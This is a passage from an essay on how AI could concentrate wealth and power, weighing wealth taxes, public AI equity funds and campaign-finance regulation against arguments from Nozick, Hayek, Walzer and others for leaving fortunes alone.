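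Income would then follow ownership, which is far more unequal than pay. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of listed shares over 0.9. The highest income score recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and low-value homes contribute little to producing computers or robots. The fastest growth may be in private companies, which most people can't invest in.

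Workers would lose bargaining power as well as income. Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power and made them easy to organize, which implies that workers might lose the vote if they lose that power. They think democracy could survive without it, much as people who no longer do physical work can stay fit by going to the gym. They suggest redistributing capital through progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances. Unlike cash payments, this would keep what they call "real power" widely spread.

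Owning shares protects people less than being able to strike, however. A strike works because it stops production, whereas a share has value only while courts and governments enforce the owner's rights. If that is correct, people need to acquire shares while they still have other ways to put pressure on a government.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. Capital can accumulate forever only if its return always exceeds what it loses in value plus what savers demand for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete so fast that he thinks a 30% annual loss is plausible. If savers demand another 3% for waiting, the next machine would have to return more than 33% a year, no matter how many already existed. He considers it more likely that capital's share would rise to perhaps 60% or 70% and stop. Stopping there rather than at 100%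 matters a great deal for wages, but less for the argument about power, which needs only a large shift toward owners.

His objection to the tax is more serious. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes half of all returns, capital has to earn 8% before tax. Firms stop installing machines that earn less, each worker has fewer machines to work with, and wages fall. The easier it is to build robots anywhere, the more of the tax workers pay. Worldwide coordination would prevent capital from moving abroad to avoid the tax, but it wouldn't prevent people from saving less. A one-time levy on existing shares avoids part of this problem because the companies already exist, though investors may fear another levy. Giving the proceeds to people as capital, rather than spending them, would also replace some of the lost saving, provided the recipients kept it.

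Other critics doubt that ownership will matter so much. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots met every material desire. He also expects people to keep paying for things because other people made them. The question about robots is a good reply to fears of poverty, but not to Pettit's argument, which applies even to a well-fed slave. Thompson's doubt that property law would survive such powerful AI is a stronger objection, because if he is right, owning shares would protect nobody.

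In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers whether a preference for human work could keep labor's share of income high. In theory it could, since machines would become plentiful while people stayed scarce. But he expects it only to slow the decline in labor's share, because capital will keep producing new things that people want more. Similarly, Americans drink far more soda than they did in 1940, but original Coca-Cola's share of sales has fallen from over half to under a fifth as rivals multiplied. And if only a few star performers earned high wages, everyone else would still need capital. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays Jones's thought experiment in which capital becomes as abundant and free as air, so its owners earn nothing from it. There would then be no need to redistribute capital, but it is far from free while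 AI companies are valued in the trillions.

### Where the taxed wealth could go

A government that taxed AI fortunes could spend the money through its general budget, hold the assets in a public fund, or give capital to individuals. All three would make the founders poorer, but only a fund or individual grants would give other people a stake.

California's Proposition 40 assigned nine-tenths of its revenue to budget spending on Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, according to Mazzucato (2026) in *Taxing Wealth Makes Sense, But It Won't Fix Our Economy*. That could do a lot of good, but when a billionaire sells shares to pay such a tax, another investor buys them, and the patients don't become owners. Mazzucato favors "pre-distribution," changing how the economy shares out its gains in the first place, over taxing them afterward. In Trammell and Patel's model, a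 flat consumption tax that finances equal payments to everyone leaves saving undisturbed, but capital still ends up completely concentrated.

A public fund keeps the assets and pays out part of the return. The Alaska Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, has over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger version for AI in June 2026. He estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

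The same $7 trillion, divided into individual grants, would come to about $20,000 a person. Sam Altman proposed something close to this in 2021. Forward Future's *A tax system built on labor is a tax system built on a melting glacier* describes his plan, in which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares if they liked, into an American Equity Fund that would give citizens both money and shares. Trammell and Patel suggest a "baby bonus," with subsidies for small inheritances and taxes on large ones, which is close to Meade's plan. Grants fit the ideal of a property-owning democracy best, but people can sell them, and those who most need cash will sell first. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend their capital, which would protect the spread of ownership but give people less control over what they own.

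Grants on this scale would narrow the wealth gap. At the share price on 30 November, each Anthropic founder had about 400,000 times the average wealth of a household in the poorer half of the country. Halving the founder's stake and giving $50,000 to a household of two or three would reduce the ratio to roughly 110,000. The founder would still have almost $13 billion, so anyone worried about what a single fortune can buy would also want a steep tax.

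### Who would vote the public's shares

Sanders based his bill on a proposal by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. The tax would reach companies that have no profits yet, and they could pay it without selling anything. Taxes in kind are unusual, but the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells in 1929, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They expect companies to challenge the share tax in court as an unconstitutional taking of property.

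Under the bill, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would issue enough new shares to give the public half their equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving every existing owner's percentage. Mixed businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not name a rate or envisage a controlling stake. They wanted a one-time tax because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. Altman's annual rate of 2.5% would take about 27 years to transfer half of a company if nobody sold the shares.

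Control would also depend on which kind of shares the fund received. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 million with one vote each. The founder has 53% of the votes. The bill requires payment in exact proportion to the existing classes, so the fund would receive 10 million ten-vote shares and 90 million ordinary ones. It would then have 50% of the votes and the founder 26%. If the fund received 100 million ordinary shares instead, it would still own half the company, but it and the founder would each have 34% of the votes.

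A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate the members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, allows no more than four members from one party and reserves seats for representatives of labor, AI safety, privacy and public safety. With exactly half the shareholder votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority but would need allies to pass one. Citizens would have no direct vote. On Pettit's view, the commission would be a source of domination unless citizens could control it, and defenders of private fortunes worry about the state holding this much power. *Sharing the Algorithm* would allow an elected board, which would give citizens more control. Giving citizens the shares directly would also give them the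 votes, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect most small shareholders to be passive, which would leave the founders with more influence than their percentage of the shares suggests.

The commission would have to promote safety and worker welfare while keeping the fund solvent. If a safety rule reduced share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Broad ownership could therefore make voters less willing to restrain AI companies. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, warns that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking this kind of insurance against regulation.

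The fund would also find it hard to pay people without losing voting power. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies typically pay no dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its 50% stake would fall to 30% after ten years and to 25% in under fourteen. Bearer-Friend and Polcz originally proposed borrowing against the shares instead, which would preserve the votes but add the risk of debt. Avi-Yonah would rather give the government a golden share, a single share with special control rights. This would separate control from money, but on its own it would not make anyone richer or reduce the founders' fortunes.

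Voluntary schemes tend not to give the public control. Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that any such deal with the Trump administration would probably involve non-voting shares or a contractual claim on revenue. At the valuations Sanders uses, a 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year and leave the founders in control.

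## The case for leaving fortunes alone

Defenders of large fortunes oppose capping them or forcing their owners to share them. Most accept that the rich have influence. Some argue that owners are entitled to their wealth however much influence it brings. Others argue that owners deserve it because they made everyone else better off. A third argument is that a free country is safer when some citizens are rich enough to defy the government.

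### Wilt Chamberlain and the AI founders

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the entitlement argument its classic form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that each person has only one life, so nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however large the total benefit. On his view, whether you justly own something depends on how you got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists the legitimate ways to get it, which are acquiring something unowned, receiving it from its rightful owner, and recovering it after an injustice.

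Nozick thought rival theories leave out how people came to have what they have. Someone applying an end-state principle looks only at how much each person has. Suppose three people have incomes of 12, 10 and 9 in one society and 20, 8 and 8 in another. An egalitarian would prefer the first, but might reconsider on learning that the person with 12 spends a week of every month there in something like slavery, and is free in the second. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that patterned principles distribute according to some trait such as need or effort. Robeyns's $10 million limit resembles an end-state principle, since an official could apply it without asking how anyone became rich.

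Nozick's best-known example begins with wealth distributed exactly as you think it should be. A million basketball fans then pay 25 cents each to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, making him $250,000 richer. This upsets your distribution, but the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on him, so it is hard to say where the injustice came in. To preserve the original distribution, the state would have to keep stopping such payments or keep taking the money back.

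*Wealth Without Limits* (Flanigan and Freiman, 2022) defends billionaires against Robeyns in a similar spirit. In an interview with Mohamed in *Don't hate billionaires like Jeff Bezos*, Flanigan and Freiman gave Taylor Swift and LeBron James as modern examples. They think we can't tell from a fortune's size whether it is fair, and that people apply a double standard when they judge the rich by how much they have but powerful politicians by how they gained power and what they do with it. They object to poverty but not to inequality as such.

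AI fortunes seem to pass Nozick's test, because customers chose to subscribe and investors chose to pay $83 for an Anthropic share. But his theory also requires redress for property taken unjustly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about an eighth of one percent of the company's value. Whether AI companies owe more to the people whose writing trained their models depends on what counts as just acquisition, which Nozick never spelled out.

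The Chamberlain example also leaves out power. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people who never bought a ticket still have to live with the power that Chamberlain's wealth gives him. Nozick thought the rich buy political influence because the state has favors to hand out, and that a state limited to protecting people from force, theft and fraud would have little worth buying. But even a minimal state needs weapons and satellites, so the companies that sell them would still have a reason to seek influence. The head of an AI company can also make decisions that affect millions of people without asking the government for anything.

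### Property as a product of law

Nozick wrote that "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor." He made an exception for the taxes that a minimal state needs, as Feser (2000) notes in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*. Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The Myth of Ownership*, reply that the comparison assumes people own their income before tax. They argue that property is a legal convention defined partly by tax law. Without taxes there would be no government, and therefore no corporations, patents or stock exchanges. They conclude that people are entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax.

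This reply is especially strong for AI fortunes. Robinson Crusoe could plausibly own a canoe he built alone on his island without any law, but a founder's stake in a corporation depends on statutes that let corporations exist, protect shareholders from the company's debts and allow some shares to carry extra votes.

In *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, Wendt accepts that taxation as such takes nothing that people are morally entitled to keep. But he argues that property conventions have a moral purpose that sets standards for what owners should be entitled to, so excessive taxation can still wrong them. That seems right, because otherwise a legislature could take everything from an unpopular minority, whose members could not complain of losing anything that was theirs. A 1% tax on billionaires is hard to call excessive, but a 100% tax above $10 million might well be.

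Murphy and Nagel's reply defeats the claim that any wealth tax is theft, but supporters of such a tax still have to show that it would make the whole system of property more just.

### What innovators give and what they keep

The argument from desert is that innovators have earned their fortunes by giving other people far more than they keep. Robeyns notes that the economist Greg Mankiw has defended the rich on grounds of desert. The most common evidence is a 2004 estimate by William Nordhaus of Yale that American innovators since the Second World War had captured 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation, meaning its value to society above the cost of producing it. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) described this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

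The share is so small because competitors catch up. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain and that their advantage then shrinks by about 20% a year. If an innovation benefits society by the same amount every year, a simplified version of the calculation is:

share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly erosion)

A discount rate of 9% reproduces his result. The other rows show what would happen if an AI company captured more at the start or kept its lead longer.

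| Initial share | Yearly erosion | Share of total surplus kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19.3% |

Nobody knows yet which row fits AI. Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is an average across the economy for a period that ended before modern AI companies existed. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to keep, so a $1.2 trillion valuation could mean that the company is giving society about $55 trillion, but it could equally mean that the company will keep far more than 2.2% of the value it creates.

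The figure also credits innovators with everything that follows from an innovation, even if someone else would soon have produced it. If a company releases a model six months before a rival would have, getting the benefits early is worth about 4% of their total value at the same discount rate. A company that kept 2.2% of the total would therefore keep about half of what it added. That may still be a fair reward, but everyone else gains much less than the figure implies.

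Defenders also point to what founders do with their money. The Bush Center's *In defense of billionaires* cites an analysis by the economist Steven Kaplan, who suggests that Tesla and SpaceX might not have survived if the government had taken a large part of what Musk made from the sale of PayPal. Musk made roughly $180 million, so a tax that started at $1 billion would not have applied. The Five and Dime tax would have taken about $6.5 million in the first year.

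### Luck, public research and market power

Some AI wealth has little to do with anything its owners did. Each Anthropic founder's stake gained almost $8 billion within about a week in late November, more than any of them could have come to deserve in that time. Nvidia was designing chips for video games before researchers found that the chips were good for training neural networks, though it also spent years on software that made them useful for research. Public agencies in the United States and Canada funded neural network research long before it was profitable.

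Flanigan and Freiman reject the idea that public investment entitles officials to tax billionaires for a return. It helps their case that published research is available to everyone, but few people turned it into a successful company. Even if the public is owed a return, that supports a tax for revenue, and only until the public has recovered its share.

Market power is a stronger objection to the argument from desert. Nordhaus's figure is low because rivals usually copy a good idea, and that is harder when training a competitive model costs billions of dollars. If an AI company can charge high prices because few others can afford to compete, part of its profit is a reward for being hard to challenge. Competition law might address this problem more directly than a wealth tax would.

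The argument that AI founders deserve their fortunes has a more basic limit as a reply to the worry about power, because a founder could deserve every dollar without deserving the political influence that comes with it. A surgeon who has saved a thousand lives may deserve a very high salary, but few people would say she deserves extra votes.

### Private fortunes as a check on the state

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a millionaire neighbor or employer has much less power over him than the lowest official who can use the force of the state. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissent costs money. If the state owns everything, its critics have to ask it to pay for their campaigns. Under capitalism they need to persuade only a few rich people, and if one refuses, another may agree. One of his examples was Friedrich Engels, who supported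 Karl Marx with money from his family's textile business.

The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a broader version of the argument in City Journal's *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* and in a 2026 book of the same name. One vote almost never decides an election, so most citizens have little reason to study policy. Organized groups such as public-sector unions and bar associations can then win favors at everyone else's expense. McGinnis thinks rich people are best placed to resist these groups, as well as overbearing officials and mobs, because they have money and needn't worry about losing their jobs. His example is urban charter schools, which depend largely on rich donors. In a passage on TaxProf Blog, he writes that a tax on ownership weakens "independent centers of initiative and judgment outside the state."

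This is the most serious argument for leaving fortunes alone, because it rests on the same fear of unchecked power as the case for the tax. But independence doesn't take a very large fortune. McGinnis told a City Journal podcast that by the rich he means people with at least $50 million. Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that if there were no other way to have people of independent means, it would be worth giving a fortune to one person in a hundred or a thousand, chosen at random. Musk's wealth on 1 December would have given about 17,800 people $50 million each.

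The argument is therefore stronger against Robeyns's $10 million limit than against a steep tax on billionaires. A defender of large fortunes could answer that some kinds of resistance cost billions, such as buying a social network that a hostile government wants to control. That is a reason to want some billionaires, but it depends on how they behave.

### How rich owners behaved in 2025 and 2026

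McGinnis describes the rich as politically balanced and notes that the richest 4% of Americans leaned slightly Democratic in 2012. The New Republic's *A Ridiculous New Book Says We Don't Love the Rich Enough* cites in reply a *Washington Post* survey of the 100 richest Americans, which found that more than 80% of their political money in 2024 went to Republicans. Both figures can be true, since the richest 4% includes millions of people. The hundred richest are a better guide to how owners of enormous fortunes behave, although Musk's donations account for some of the tilt.

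Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg all had prominent seats at Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Krugman, in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, argues that criticism of billionaires became mainstream because people saw technology executives fawning over the new president. He cites the political scientist Andrew Hall's study of politicians' fundraising emails, which found very few negative mentions of the very rich before 2025. Musk went on to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body within the administration, and someone who helps run the government is poorly placed to act as an outside check on it. In Hanauer and colleagues, Hanauer and Volsky charge that Musk appears to have used the position to benefit his businesses dozens of times.

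The best evidence for McGinnis is that Musk then broke with Trump. In June 2025 he publicly attacked the president's tax and spending bill, which few Republican politicians dared to do. Trump responded by suggesting that the government could save money by ending Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk was rich enough to be personally independent, but his company SpaceX depended on government work.

AI companies have similar reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which buys their products and influences where they can build data centers and sell chips. Competition adds to the pressure, because an owner who defies the government risks losing business to one who doesn't. Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, quotes Robert Reich's description of companies spending ever more on lobbying for laws that give them an advantage over rivals. Even the sympathetic reviewer in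 City AM's *Why democracy needs the rich* wishes the rich used their independence more actively.

George Thomas recalls John Adams's warning to Thomas Jefferson that the rich and the ignorant together could empower a demagogue. Two years under one president show that wealth doesn't reliably produce opposition, though they can't show how rich owners behave in general. This doesn't refute Friedman's argument, which requires only a few dissenting patrons. But the argument is weaker when a handful of people own most of the wealth, because a dissident they turn down has fewer others to ask.

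### Whether a tax would move power to officials

Schrager (2026), in *Taxing the wealthy won't reduce their power*, accepts that concentrated wealth can give people too much power, and notes that nobody elected Musk. But she objects that a tax would hand that power to bureaucrats. Officials answer to the public in theory, but she expects more influence to make them more corrupt, whereas billionaires at least face markets and shareholders. She also asks who would decide how much wealth is too much, and warns that a government could later lower a $1 billion threshold or use the tax against its political enemies.

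A tax transfers money, but not all the power that came with it. A billionaire can spend $250 million on one party's candidates, while officials who receive the same sum in taxes may not legally do so. According to a study by the Cato Institute, federal taxes will raise $5.6 trillion in 2026. The Five and Dime tax would increase federal tax revenue by about 12% if it raised the $680 billion a year that its supporters expect. Officials would gain a lot of influence if they could distribute the money as they liked, but very little if Congress used it to cut other taxes.

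Flanigan and Freiman share Schrager's view of accountability. They think that people who run companies usually have to answer to the public more than government officials do. Customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country. But people who never use an AI model can't influence its maker by canceling a subscription, and other shareholders can't outvote founders who hold a majority of the votes. Voters can at least remove the politicians who appoint officials. Liberal Currents' *Billionaires Are Hoarding Power, Not Money* concludes that economic power needs checks just as political power does.

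Schrager's fear about political enemies is harder to answer. Valuing assets leaves room for judgment, and even the value of listed shares depends on the date chosen. An administration could overvalue a critic's company and undervalue a friend's. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by fixing the rates in law, using average share prices over a year and letting owners appeal to independent courts. Private companies would remain a problem because they have no daily share price to average. A government can already misuse existing taxes, as Trump showed in 2025 when he threatened to remove Harvard's tax exemption, but a new tax on a few hundred people would give it another way to punish opponents.

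### Which taxes the arguments rule out

Some of these arguments apply to every wealth tax, while others apply only to one meant to reduce its payers' power.

| Argument | Moderate tax for revenue | Tax meant to shrink fortunes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's entitlement | Wrong, except to fund a minimal state | Wrong |
| Wendt's limit on excessive taxation | Acceptable | Wrong if excessive |
| Desert through social benefit | Acceptable if innovators keep a fair reward | Wrong if it takes that reward |
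| Independent fortunes protect dissent | Acceptable if owners stay independent | Wrong if too few independent owners remain |
| Officials would gain power | A weaker objection | The main target |

Of the arguments for leaving fortunes alone, only strict entitlement rules out a wealth tax however low the rate, and it depends on a very strong idea of ownership. *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* concludes that a just tax on owning something is incompatible with full moral ownership of it but compatible with several slightly weaker forms of ownership. Nozick himself later endorsed inheritance taxes, according to Salsman.

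Schrager opposes wealth taxes whether they are meant to raise revenue or to curb political power, because she thinks they are nearly impossible to collect and discourage investment. She also objects to using taxes to curb power, but not to raise revenue, and she says the very rich could pay more. The Cato study likewise prefers taxes on consumption, which it argues would still fully tax billionaires.

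A government could also abuse a tax meant to limit political power more easily than one meant to raise revenue. A legislature can set the rate of a revenue tax by weighing how much it raises against what it costs the economy. Limiting power requires someone to decide how much power is too much, and the people deciding may be the owners' political rivals. Applying the same rule to everyone above a high threshold would reduce that risk, because it would cost the government's rich supporters as much as its rich critics.

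## The case for regulating what money can do

A government that fears the political power of the rich could restrict what they do with their money instead of limiting how much they own. Ritz (2026), in *Wealth Taxes Are a Dangerous Distraction*, prefers laws of this kind to a wealth tax large enough to eliminate billionaires. Such laws mostly leave investment and charitable giving alone, but they work only if they cover the main ways the rich turn wealth into political power.

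### Walzer's blocked exchanges

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave this position its philosophical basis in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He thought different goods belong to different spheres of life, each with its own standard for who should get what. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to candidates who persuade voters, and luxuries to whoever can pay for them. A politician may justly have more power than his neighbor, as long as his office doesn't get him better doctors, better schools for his children or business opportunities. Likewise, a businesswoman may justly be much richer than her neighbor if her money doesn't buy her more influence over government.

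Walzer therefore argues in *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)* that we must decide what money can buy before we ask how to distribute it. He calls sales that a society forbids "blocked exchanges". *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, lists human beings, political power, criminal justice and exemption from jury duty among the things money may not buy. Citizens can't sell their votes, and officials can't sell their decisions. If every ban worked, Musk could own many houses and rockets and still have no more political power than anyone else.

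But the rich rarely need to buy votes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the rich influence politics mostly by buying television time. Advertising is an ordinary commodity, so a campaign advertisement belongs to both the market and politics, and people disagree about which standard should apply. Claassen and Herzog (2021), in *Making Power Explicit*, object that a neat separation of spheres hides how economic and political power shape each other. A legislature therefore has to decide which transactions to restrict, rather than simply declare politics off limits to money.

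### Which tool closes which channel

The usual tools each cover part of a channel.

| Tool | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution limits | Large gifts to candidates | Spending that donors do not coordinate with a candidate |
| Disclosure | Secret funding | Influence that owners are happy to use openly |
| Public financing and vouchers | Candidates' dependence on rich donors | Outside spending |
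| Lobbying rules | Gifts to officials, undisclosed lobbying, quick moves from office to lobbying firm | The advantage of being able to hire more lobbyists |
| Media ownership rules | One owner's control of many outlets | Control of one important outlet |
| Competition law | Mergers and conduct that entrench dominant companies | Companies that became dominant by being better |
| Regulation of AI developers | Decisions about safety, access and use | Owners' influence over the regulations |

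A tax on personal wealth would hardly affect lobbying, because companies pay for most of it. Hanauer and colleagues report an estimate that corporations receive $220 in tax benefits for every dollar they spend on lobbying. Even if the true return were a tenth of that, a company would still have a strong reason to lobby after a tax had halved its founder's fortune.

Media ownership is hard to address by either method. *Billionaires Shouldn't Just Pay More, They Should Have Less* (Volsky, 2026) blames concentrated wealth for damage to the press and cites the *Washington Post*, which laid off at least a third of its staff in February 2026. Bezos bought the paper in 2013 for $250 million. Neither a limit on how many outlets one person may own nor a tax that left him with $1 billion would have prevented the purchase.

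Direct regulation is the best answer to the power that comes from running an AI company. A law can require safety tests, forbid dangerous uses or guarantee customers fair access, and it applies no matter who owns the shares. However, the people it binds can try to influence it. AI companies and their leading figures had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Theodore Roosevelt described the same difficulty in a 1910 speech quoted by the think tank Demos: "There can be no effective control of corporations while their political activity remains." The other tools therefore depend partly on campaign finance law, where American regulators have the least freedom.

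### What American courts allow

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit what people give to a candidate, because a large gift might be a bribe, but not what they spend on their own political speech. Kavanaugh (2026), writing for the Court, repeated *Buckley*'s reasoning that nearly every way of reaching the public costs money, so limiting spending reduces how much people can say and how many hear it.

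The Court also rejected the argument from political equality. As Dorf (2020), in *Mike Bloomberg, the Billionaire Loophole, Unilateral Disarmament, and a Wealth Tax*, recalls, it called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's voices "wholly foreign to the First Amendment." Later decisions went further:

- In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. A federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt anyone, neither can gifts to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs rest on that reasoning.
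- In 2011, the Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave extra public money to candidates whose opponents outspent them, as OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports.
- In 2014, it struck down the limit on the total that one person could give to federal candidates and parties.
- In June 2026, it struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates.

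After the last of these decisions, a legislature may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it. The Court expressly rejected "undue influence" as a reason, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), a summary by the FEC, the federal agency that enforces the rules. Limits on contributions to individual candidates, disclosure rules and the ban on routing money to a candidate through an intermediary remain in force.

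Maine tried to go further in November 2024, when nearly 75% of its voters approved a limit on gifts to super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine said the law barred anyone from giving a political committee more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates. The court permanently blocked the law in July 2025 because it thought *Citizens United* ruled out such limits, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025). The case then went to a federal appeals court.

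These rulings lead some lawyers who would prefer campaign finance rules to consider a tax. Dorf sees three obstacles to the rules: Congress would have to pass them, the Court would have to change course, and they would have to work. A wealth tax that brought fortunes down to about $50 million would avoid the last two, at least in principle. He estimates that someone with that much might spend tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on politics, compared with tens or hundreds of millions for a multibillionaire. Another law professor once asked him how the state can let rich people spend money on any frivolous pleasure but not on political speech. The tax would avoid that objection because taxpayers could spend whatever they had left on either.

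But the tax faces legal risks too. Dorf thinks the Court might wrongly treat it as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. *Wealth Tax* (2010), an earlier post on the same blog, raises the concern that a tax meant to quiet the rich might violate the First Amendment, because courts can strike down a law that never mentions speech if its purpose is to restrict certain speakers. A legislator who wants the tax to limit political power might therefore be wise to talk mostly about revenue.

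### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Courts allow governments to add money to politics. Seattle voters approved a voucher program in 2015, and since 2017 residents have received four $25 vouchers to give to candidates in each regular city election. To qualify, candidates must collect signatures and $10 contributions from residents and accept limits on private donations. A property tax raises $3 million a year for the program.

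The best study compares Seattle's council races in 2017 and 2019 with earlier ones, and with races in other large cities in Washington and California. University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) reports that the program increased total donations per race by 53%, the number of donors by 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. Incumbents also won much less often. The rise in donations is to be expected when the city gives people money to donate. The effects on candidates and incumbents are more impressive, because they suggest that people ran who otherwise couldn't have afforded to. The Brennan Center adds that contributions over $250 fell by 93%, though the limits on private donations probably explain much of that.

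Participation in Seattle's voucher program remains low. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*, the city sent out about 517,000 packets in 2025, and 45,773 residents, or 9%, used at least one voucher, down slightly from 48,071 in 2021. Candidates received $3.7 million, and the program spent another $1.9 million on staff, mailing and other costs. Every winning candidate took part. Sanford's *What happens to money set aside for unused Democracy Vouchers?* notes that about 114,000 people voted to renew the program in August 2025, far more than had used it that year.

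Critics say that vouchers push big donors into super PACs. Grimes (2025), in *In Seattle Elections, Dark Money Follows Competition, Not Democracy Vouchers*, responds with research by the sociologist Jennifer Heerwig. Outside spending rose as much or more in Oakland, San Diego and Spokane as in Seattle, and Heerwig's preliminary analysis found no effect of vouchers once she controlled for how competitive each race was. Grimes works for the institute that led the program's design. Controlling for competitiveness could also hide an effect, because vouchers make races more competitive, and competitive races attract outside money, as Grimes acknowledges. Heerwig's result is evidence that donors didn't simply redirect their money, but vouchers may still have raised outside spending by making elections closer.

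Vouchers can't keep a determined billionaire out of elections. The $3.7 million that Seattle's candidates received from them in 2025 is about 1.5% of what Musk gave in 2024. The German Marshall Fund's *Democracy Vouchers* describes how the city stopped presenting the program as a counterweight to big money and now says its purpose is to bring ordinary people into politics. There is fairly good evidence that vouchers achieve this more modest aim.

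### Corporate power and the income tax

Some critics think both campaign rules and wealth taxes come too late in the process. In *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, Marquis (2026) calls wealth taxes justified and overdue, but argues that wealth will keep concentrating in the same few hands until governments confront corporate power directly. Americans have linked private fortunes, monopoly and political power since the nineteenth century, and have proposed both antimonopoly laws and taxes in response, according to Tax Notes.

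Marquis's argument fits AI companies well. If no competitor can challenge a company's lead, taxing its founders leaves that lead intact, and the profits make new fortunes for whoever holds the shares next. But rich owners can also use their money to defend the rules that made their companies dominant, so reducing their fortunes might make competition law easier to enforce. His argument is therefore a good reason to do more than tax wealth, but a weaker one for delaying the tax.

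Others would tax the incomes of the rich instead of their holdings. Cummins-Smith (2026), in *Tax the Wealthy, Not Wealth*, accepts that concentrated wealth can be dangerous, but he thinks wealth taxes raise little, do little about inequality and distract from better ways to tax the rich. Democracy Journal's *The Taxman Cometh* argues for strengthening the income tax, including on income from wealth.

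Taxing the income of the rich more heavily could raise a lot of money, but it would do much less about their power. Bloomberg Government's *States Should Avoid Using ‘Wealth Tax’ Rhetoric for Income Taxes* notes that a surtax on high incomes never reaches fortunes that grow outside the income tax base. The legal scholar Ray Madoff, interviewed in Chicago Booth's *How to Fix the American Tax System*, says the truly rich often have little or no taxable income because they live on loans and tax-free inheritances. She would bring inheritances and investment gains into the income tax. Suppose that meant taxing gains every year at 40%. A founder whose $20 billion in shares grew by 7%, or $1.4 billion, would owe $560 million, and his fortune would still grow by $840 million before his living costs. Such a tax can slow a fortune's growth but can't reverse it, because it takes only part of each year's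 gain.

### Is taxing wealth like disarmament?

Icardi borrows the comparison between limiting wealth and disarmament from Christian Schemmel's *Why Relational Egalitarians Should Care About Distributions* (2011). Schemmel argues that a society of equals needs strict limits on economic inequality, partly because inequality gives some people the means to dominate others. He thinks limiting wealth would be less intrusive and more effective than policing its use.

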